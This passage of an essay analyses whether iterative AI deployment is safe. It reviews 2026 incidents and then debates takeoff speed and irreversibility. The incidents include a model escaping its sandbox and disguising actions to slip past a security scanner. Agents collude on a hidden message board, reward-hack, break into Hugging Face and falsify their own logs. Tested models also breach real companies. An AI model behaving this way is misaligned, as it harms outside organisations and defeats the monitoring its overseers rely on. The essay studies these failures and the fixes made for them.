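A fuller example involved no public release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI allowed limited use of the model inside the company, under monitoring, and it behaved in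 ways that the existing evaluations had not caught.

In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement and had been told to post results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for submitting them on a public website, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, should have prevented this. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the result. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up on that part of the task.

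In another case, the model found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to obtain them even though they were private. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It disclosed this openly in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts.

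OpenAI had designed its evaluations for models that work on shorter tasks, so they missed this behaviour. Its safeguards had a similar weakness because they judged one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and trained this model to do better. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. According to OpenAI, improvement on these evaluations was accompanied by safer behaviour in use.

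Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted acts than before, and OpenAI judged that all the acts they missed were of low severity. By 20 July, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

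This is close to an ideal case for the feedback argument. Few people had access, somebody noticed the fault, OpenAI could stop the model, and the next version benefited. OpenAI learned this without exposing the public to the model, so the case supports cautious internal deployment better than wide release. OpenAI describes the speedrun incident as part of an internal evaluation, not ordinary work, so a sufficiently long and realistic test can also expose this sort of fault.

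The evidence that the repair worked is weaker than the evidence of the fault. OpenAI designed the safeguards, chose the replays, graded the misses and wrote the account. There were few replays, and the model did not always attempt the same misconduct the second time, so a replay might have been uneventful even without the safeguards. Testing on known failures also cannot show how well the monitor would detect new kinds of failure.

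Some of the missed acts look more serious than "low-severity" suggests. In one, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines, with no good reason to do either. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The safeguards did not stop the command, which did no damage only because it happened to time out before taking effect.

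OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry but could not take back the method, which other participants had already seen. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. No harm came of this, because the secret was only a better way to train a small model. A dangerous secret would have been no easier for OpenAI to take back.

### The attack on Hugging Face

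On the day that account appeared, OpenAI's security staff found evidence that the company's agents had broken into another company. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran them without all the safeguards of its public products and relied on isolation to prevent harm. Most of the agents involved used a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Others used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company sells a version of that model.

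Trouble had begun in training two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note for others in a shared internal service. Other agents found the note and added their own, so agents that should have worked in isolation now had a message board. Late in May, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden use of the internet. Its significance did not reach the leaders who later had to respond.

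OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The repair had wiped the board, but agents had built another by the next day.

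Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, obtained some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, through a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out suspicious signals, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company still did not know whose agents had attacked it.

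Safeguards on other companies' models hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused to process the attack data because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It turned to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

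OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On 19 July, an alert flagged the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems, which had no role in the attack. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials and asked the company about them. The two companies' evidence matched, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its responsibility on 21 July. If the agents had not also broken into the research systems, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

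The warning signs were therefore visible for weeks before anyone acted on them properly, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. Twenty-two days passed between the alert of 27 June and the alert that led to the discovery. OpenAI has since said that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company already knew what had happened when it refined its monitors for the investigation. The staff who received the June alert also understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue, so a quicker alert would have helped only if someone had responded by stopping the agents.

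### What the investigators found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

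Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym included some software weaknesses by mistake that nobody could exploit in the required way. The agents soon found a general way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the evaluation and believed that the scoring program would reject answers reached by cheating. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

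METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. Some refused. One wrote in its chain of thought, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

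METR also found that at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. This makes it harder to learn from such events than from air accidents, where investigators can assume that the aircraft did not alter its flight recorder. All the falsified entries that METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed subtler alterations. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the inquiry under the same title, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans and that their target was the scorer.

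The inquiry was more independent than OpenAI's account of the long-running model, but OpenAI still limited it by choosing which dates investigators could examine and keeping the right to remove confidential information from their report. The inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response worked. The investigators spent six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not run the main model. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced how it handled the drafting.

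METR has asked for future investigators to have broader powers than it received, including the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind, according to The Decoder. Investigators would need that search to explain why the agents behaved as they did, and not only what they did.

Even the agents' immediate motive remains slightly uncertain. In its August account, OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main motive, while METR gives more weight to the agents' curiosity about the scorer. The difference matters for the fix, because hiding the solutions better would have hindered the search without addressing the curiosity. OpenAI and METR agree, though, that the agents were trying to get a passing score by illegitimate means, which researchers call reward hacking.

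OpenAI responded by tightening the isolation of its research systems and making chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It paused some training while it made these changes.

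One result counts in favour of OpenAI's public products. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, the tendency fell more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls. The company whose systems the raw model encountered was more exposed to it than ChatGPT's users were, so keeping a capable system in the laboratory no longer guarantees that its mistakes will stay there.

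### Breaches that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an outside security company, had provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open.

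The models had instructions to break into fictional targets, but they reached real systems and mostly assumed these were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. It eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A newer research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised the target was real.

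Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is reasonable for a model that believed what its makers had told it, but it fits Opus 4.7 badly. Anthropic also sees the newest model's conduct as grounds for cautious optimism, but warns that three incidents under different conditions are not an experiment.

The delay is more troubling than the explanation. The earliest breach dates from April, and although the transcripts showed it, the developer, the tester and the victims all missed it for about three months. Anthropic identified all three breaches on 24 July, the day after it began to look. It began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

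Google's Gemini had done much the same in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one test, the model was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and guessed its way into the real company's service. It entered two other companies' systems with credentials it found online. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner, which was again Irregular. One of Anthropic's incidents also occurred because a fictional target had a real company's name. Hindustan Times adds that Irregular was involved in incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Meta too. Because several developers relied on the same contractor, a weakness in its work could affect them all.

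According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July. Google informed the companies and the American authorities but didn't tell the public until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the breaches in September. Google said that the model had caused no damage and had stopped once it recognised real companies. It also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which outsiders look for security weaknesses and report them. That comparison is too favourable to Google, because companies that offer bug bounties invite outsiders to test their systems.

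### How long it took to notice

The table shows how much time passed between each event, its discovery and its public disclosure. One case, involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, occurred in June 2026, was discovered in August and was disclosed in September.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Approximate delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot | From 7 February 2023 | Within days, by users | At once, by users | Days, then none |
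| GPT-4o flattery | 25 April 2025 | Within about two days | By 29 April 2025 | Two days, then two days |
| OpenAI's long-running model | No dates given | No dates given | 20 July 2026 | Unknown |
| First message board among OpenAI's agents | 12 May 2026 | Late May, by one internal team | August 2026 | Two weeks, then more than two months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | By 13 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Nine days at OpenAI, then one day |
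| Claude breaches | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Three months for the earliest, then six days |
| Gemini breaches | May 2026 | Late July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | Two to three months, then seven weeks |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 | Two months, then one month |

Public products had the shortest delays. Millions of people can see a chatbot's rude or flattering answer and complain about it, whereas an agent's actions may be recorded only in a log that nobody reads. This partly supports developers who say they learn more from real use than from tests. But the fastest feedback is about faults that users can see in a conversation, and these have done less damage than those that took months to find.

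The developer's own monitoring rarely gave the first useful warning. Users exposed Bing's problems, a victim detected the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic reviewed its transcripts after another company disclosed a failure. Anthropic's review is the best evidence that disclosure works, because one company's failure helped another find its own within days of looking. NASA collects reports of near misses in aviation for the same purpose, but Anthropic began its search only after a real attack had become public. If anyone had noticed and shared the first Claude breach in April, Google might have checked its internet connections before May.

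Once developers found a fault, they could usually contain it quickly by withdrawing an update, closing a connection or replacing stolen credentials. But shutting down the research model behind the Hugging Face attack took longer than OpenAI first thought. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by 23 July, then found another copy of one version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

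Developers have been less successful at removing the tendencies behind these failures. OpenAI illustrates reward hacking with an old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers have known about reward hacking for a decade, and developers patch each new form of it. Yet OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to its research model, because the training rewarded it. The failures have also become more serious since the boat-racing experiment, and in 2026 agents broke into a company.

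In its June progress report, METR (2026) described a wider pattern of agents routinely deceiving people or overstepping their limits to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious action to gain power over the long term. This difference in aims helps explain why people could still repair the damage. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a better score, and the attack ended when their runs ended or they lost access.

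None of the faults in these cases was beyond repair. Some leaked information can never become secret again, but every organisation affected survived, and the developers kept enough control to investigate and change their systems. These cases therefore support the claim that developers can learn from failures of this size. They do not show how developers would fare against a system that tried to stop them from intervening, because both defenders and critics of iterative deployment would expect the failures so far to have been survivable.

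## Do frequent small releases make a sudden catastrophe less likely?

Every organisation hit by the failures of 2026 survived, and defenders of iterative deployment don't put that down to luck. They argue that if each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, each surprise should be only slightly worse than the last. On this view, gradual release teaches developers and also limits the harm to everyone else from what developers fail to learn.

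### What small steps are supposed to prevent

The simplest way frequent small releases protect against catastrophe is by limiting damage. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. When people find one today, the developer can block it in the next version. If capability rose very fast, developers might have to block every jailbreak before release, because a system could become too powerful to modify safely before they had a fix ready.

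Small steps also give institutions time to change. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would give governments time to regulate and people time to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low." Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm a given AI ability does once it has spread. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow transition to help safety research especially. They thought researchers who could see the threat clearly might do work several times more valuable, and public alarm might lead to hundreds of times as much of it.

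People can also build defences against weak systems before strong ones arrive. Zaremba makes this case in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), written for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Fires burned down cities until people invented hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Early electrical systems electrocuted workers and bystanders until there were insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing bodies. Zaremba wants similar layers of protection around AI, and the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants towards them. He says OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now regards as only part of the problem.

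His historical examples are less reassuring than he intends. People installed hydrants after the fires, and he notes that society took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but has only years to adapt to AI.

Software security offers a better example of defenders finding flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to fix bugs before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Disclosing a flaw does not repair every computer that has it, but defenders got a head start because Anthropic held back the public release. If everyone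 had received the model at once, attackers could have started looking for flaws on the same day, so the episode supports staged release more than frequent release.

### The overhang argument

Defenders of early release also say that holding systems back creates its own danger, which they call capability overhang, where ability builds up unused or unseen and could take effect all at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents their reasoning as sympathetically as possible, although neither of its two authors fully accepts it. "Takeoff" means the rise from roughly human-level AI to far more powerful systems.

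AI's capabilities depend heavily on computing power. If companies stopped training larger models while chipmakers kept improving their chips, whoever resumed training could jump several generations at once. Companies that always use the computing power available leave less room for such a jump. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many at the company therefore thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. Withholding finished models could have a similar effect, because a rival might later release an equally strong model to a public that had seen nothing like it.

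In early 2024, newspapers reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars for chip production. Critics pointed out that making so many new chips would create exactly the surplus he had warned about.

A commenter on the post also objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another tried to estimate how much a pause now would shorten the later, more dangerous period. If better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better hardware, and a pause stops only work on algorithms, then a six-month pause would shorten that period by about three months. On those figures, the pause is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than two present ones. A third commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now, which would mean the pause is not worthwhile.

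Both figures are guesses, and the calculation assumes that chips keep improving during the pause, which they might not. As the third commenter also noted, chip production depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few participants could slow it down too. The overhang argument is therefore a weak reason to rule out a pause, though it is a good reason to design one carefully.

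### Continuous progress can still be fast

In 2018, Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the best-known case for gradual progress. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will probably build AI that is slightly worse. That AI would be extremely useful, and many people would be trying to profit from it, so it would transform the world before the more powerful AI arrived.

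Christiano defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. His "slow" scenario therefore leaves only a few years in which AI is obviously changing everything, and he warned that people could easily waste them if they had not prepared.

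Critics answered that chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but achieve very different results, an example Soares also uses. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in a modern economy, whereas developers select every AI model for usefulness, so the intermediate models should be useful too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected this in a 2021 exchange with him, arguing that a system can contain 95% of the necessary technology and have less than 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite almost could, but that gave the world no time to adapt. Christiano was not certain of his view, and later put the chance of an economic takeoff without the four-year warning at about 30%.

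Yudkowsky also expected laws and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so society would have adapted very little by the time powerful AI appeared. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree that institutions will adopt AI slowly, but they find this reassuring. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that a sudden advance in AI methods need not have sudden effects, because people must still build products with those methods and then slowly change how they work.

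Their historical example is electricity. Its benefits had still not shown up in productivity statistics nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to stay small enough to be safe.

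Slow adoption can also expose faults while few people depend on a system. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool, sold by the company Epic, that looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help to a doctor who has yet to make the diagnosis.

This argument is convincing for hospitals, cars and factories, where somebody has to choose to adopt the technology before it can do much harm, but less convincing for harm that requires no such choice. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI's risks as arising mainly from deployment rather than development, but the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a test. Slow adoption may even favour attackers, because one criminal group can start using a new model the day it appears, while the defence may depend on thousands of hospitals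 and water companies installing an update.

Gradual release therefore needs more than smooth technical progress to work as protection. Each step must bring only a small increase in the abilities that matter, and the public must see it. People also need enough time to respond before the next step, and the releases must not shorten that time by speeding up the race to build advanced AI.

### Are the steps small?

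On the broadest measure, new releases are small steps. The research institute Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-6 Astra scores 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model, so the pace has hardly changed since GPT-5.

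By contrast, scores on one demanding test rose sharply in about six months. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI agents into unfamiliar games without instructions and leaves them to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In July, the foundation's page on Claude Opus 5 listed a score of 30.2% for that model. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 0.5% and 62.7% scores were both measured with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, so a change of harness cannot explain the rise.

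Both measures can be right. Suppose, to simplify, that winning a game takes 20 correct moves in a row. A model that gets each move right 80% of the time will win about 1% of games, while one that does so 98% of the time will win about 67%. Steady improvement at individual moves produces a leap in the win rate because a single mistake loses the game.

Many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended company, also require a long series of successful actions. A model slightly more reliable than its predecessor at each action could therefore be far more likely to complete the whole task. An average over dozens of tests would show little of this increase. The index is good evidence that general ability is growing steadily, but a developer also needs to know how close a system is to completing each dangerous task from start to finish.

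Trager's condition for iterative deployment, that releases be frequent and changes minor, is therefore harder to meet than it sounds. He also told Nolan he found it strange for OpenAI to rely less on mathematical proof of safety when it could use every tool available.

### Does the public see the frontier?

Gradual release can prepare people only for systems they know about. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview before the public could. OpenAI's staff used the long-running model inside the company, and the public learned of its misconduct only after OpenAI had contained it. Both companies had good reasons for caution, but restricting access in this way widens the gap between the strongest system that exists and the strongest one most people have tried. If the gap grows, the next release, leak or escape will expose the public to a large jump in capability after a series of small ones.

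Even a released model can have abilities that nobody has noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled its makers because it had solved open problems in mathematics. The Decoder explains that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material when it ran short of space. With those two changes, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

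ARC Prize defended its standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, but a fair comparison doesn't necessarily show everything a model can do. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, far above its best result on the standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the figures come from different harnesses and exaggerate the improvement between the models.

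The hidden ability here was skill at puzzle games, but the same could happen with hacking. A developer might test a model, find it too weak to be dangerous and release it, and then someone might make it dangerous by changing two settings. Early release doesn't prevent this form of overhang. It does make the hidden ability more likely to be found, since many outsiders will try setups the developer never considered. Whether that helps depends on who finds the ability first and whether the developer can still withdraw the model.

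### Is there time between the steps?

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in July 2026 that the lead had changed 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, and that models had held it for a median of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

At 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress comes to about two points on the index. By that measure, companies are releasing often and changing little, as Trager recommends. But the releases come from competing companies that train their models separately and keep many of their findings private. A lesson from one company's model may reach its rivals late or not at all, and may not apply to their systems. It also took more than seven weeks for anyone to notice the Claude and Gemini breaches of 2026,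 so a new model will often have taken the lead before people understand the old one's faults.

Releasing more often makes each step smaller but doesn't give anyone more time. If capability grows by 15 points a year, the public faces the same system at the end of the year whether a company makes one large release or twelve small monthly ones. The twelve releases are better if people learn something from each before the next arrives. If learning takes six months, the lessons of the first release become available only when the seventh comes out.

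Defenders also have to finish before the ability spreads beyond anyone's control. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Nobody can recall those models once people have downloaded them. Anthropic's partners therefore had a useful but temporary head start, because anyone may soon be able to use similar models to attack software that the partners leave unrepaired.

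### Do releases speed up the race?

In 2023 OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. If a release makes the next model arrive six months sooner, people have six fewer months to adapt, which undoes some of the protection that small releases are meant to provide.

The usual example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's management had reportedly declared a "code red". In January, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know his company had made Google dance. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen not to release it then. It launched Claude in March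 2023.

The order of events shows that ChatGPT hurried companies into releasing products, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT hurried the underlying research. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and Google had demonstrated a capable conversational model in 2021. The companies were already building larger models, and the most visible change was their willingness to let the public use them.

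Later progress is consistent with a larger effect. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Models funded in the excitement of 2023 would have come out at about that time. But developers were also learning to train models to reason at length before answering, which could explain much of the acceleration without ChatGPT. No study seems to have separated the two causes. ChatGPT probably sped up development, because it showed investors how large the market was, but nobody can say by how many months.

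Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races, which they consider an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat owners, meatpackers and early airlines neglected safety to compete until regulators made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber's unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But those companies were competing to sell a service on public roads, where crashes were visible and a regulator could revoke a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races to develop AI methods and leave military AI out of their analysis, so their examples are weak evidence about a contest between laboratories, or between governments, to build the most capable model in private.

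Releases also alert people other than competitors. Few legislators had thought about language models before they could use one. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. If a release speeds up regulation more than it speeds up research, it may still leave society better prepared. So far, laws have taken years to pass, while new leading models have arrived every few weeks.

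### How many corrections fit before a deadline?

A fix may come too late if capability grows quickly while developers are working on it. Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months, and that one cycle of finding a fault, fixing it and checking the fix takes *c* months. During each cycle, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*c*/*d*). If *d* is four months, capability grows by a factor of about 1.4 in a two-month cycle, so the repaired system still resembles the one in which the fault appeared. In an eight-month cycle, capability grows by a factor of four, and the system the fix was designed for may have been replaced by the time the fix is ready.

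The example also assumes that at some level of capability, a failure would prevent any further attempt. Whether such a level exists is disputed, but if it does, it acts as a deadline. The example places it at an illustrative 64 times today's capability, which is six doublings or 24 months away. The last column of the table adds an invented assumption that each cycle has an independent 30% chance of solving the most important problem.

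| Length of a cycle | Growth during each cycle | Cycles before the deadline | Chance that the problem is still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 12 | 1% |
| 4 months | 2 times | 6 | 12% |
| 8 months | 4 times | 3 | 34% |

In every row, progress is perfectly smooth and the world reaches the same capability on the same date. The rows differ only in how many times people can try again after a failure. Slower progress allows more attempts, but the number is still finite. If capability doubled once a year, six doublings would take six years, enough time for nine eight-month cycles. A problem that needed ten cycles would still be unsolved at the deadline, even if progress had been gradual.

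The table optimistically treats the cycles as equal attempts at one problem. The problem changes as systems grow more capable, so a success in the second cycle may need repeating in the tenth. More frequent releases also add cycles only if they help people find faults sooner or check repairs faster.

AI might shorten the cycle by doing some of the safety research. The essay *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring the speed of AI progress by how much useful alignment work people can do during the transition, rather than by how many months it lasts. The number of cycles in the calculation depends on *d* divided by *c*, so if AI made capabilities grow ten times faster and also made fixing faults ten times faster, the same number of cycles would fit before the deadline.

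Some parts of a repair are hard to speed up, though. Suppose a two-month cycle consists of one month of technical work and one month of notifying victims, arguing about responsibility and agreeing on new rules. If AI makes research ten times faster, capability doubles about every 12 days and the technical work takes three days, but the rest still takes a month. Capability would then grow almost sevenfold in each cycle, and only two full cycles would fit before the deadline instead of twelve.

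## Is there a point after which a mistake cannot be corrected?

Counting the repair cycles left before a deadline makes sense only if there is one. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the deadline comes when AI grows strong enough to overpower the people who would otherwise repair it. Making such a system would be a critical try, meaning an attempt that could not be repeated if it failed. Some of their best-known critics accept that superintelligence would involve a critical try, but dispute how well working with weaker systems can prepare people for it.

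### Before and after

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into the period before any AI or group of AIs can kill everyone or resist its makers' attempts to align it, and the period after. It argues that developers have to align their AI in the first period because they would not survive a failure in the second. But the alignment must still hold in the second period, when the AI knows it has an option it never had during testing. Developers therefore cannot safely test their methods in those conditions, however many experiments they run on weaker systems.

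Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a dictator. Suppose you are thinking of giving your co-worker Bob absolute power over your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town and watch what he does. The townspeople he might bully can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, but once he rules the country he could order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election. If Bob behaves well in the town, you can't tell from the trial whether he is decent or just patient.

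Bob is at least the same man in both jobs, whereas an AI might change a great deal as it became superintelligent, and it might build successors that work differently inside. Developers could then apply what they had learned about the earlier system to the later one only if they also understood how such minds change, and they could not have tested that understanding either.

Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it has a chance to take over, and train it not to use the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. An AI that has been told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands it in detail. Developers could also read the AI's internal states to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That would require a good theory of how the AI thinks, which could not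 be fully tested until the AI had such an opportunity.

To show how badly evidence can mislead, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and will destroy the Earth if it fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newton's mechanics want to accept. Their theory has made superb predictions in a thousand areas, but it breaks down near the speed of light, so the delivery would fail. Their only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that the theory cannot explain. A regulator would have to refuse the delivery because of that drift. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator could tell that it should refuse, which is partly why they want humanity to stop trying to build superintelligence entirely.

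The example also helps their opponents a little, because astronomers had a warning. They knew of the unexplained drift by 1859, more than half a century before Einstein accounted for it. But it was hard to know that this anomaly mattered more than all the successful predictions. OpenAI faced a much less serious version of the problem in 2025, when it let good test results outweigh its expert testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off.

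### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in May 2026 because he thought many people working on AI safety had misunderstood it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses three historical failures to explain what he means by having one try. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and "Murphy’s Curse" alludes to Murphy’s law, the saying that anything that can go wrong will.

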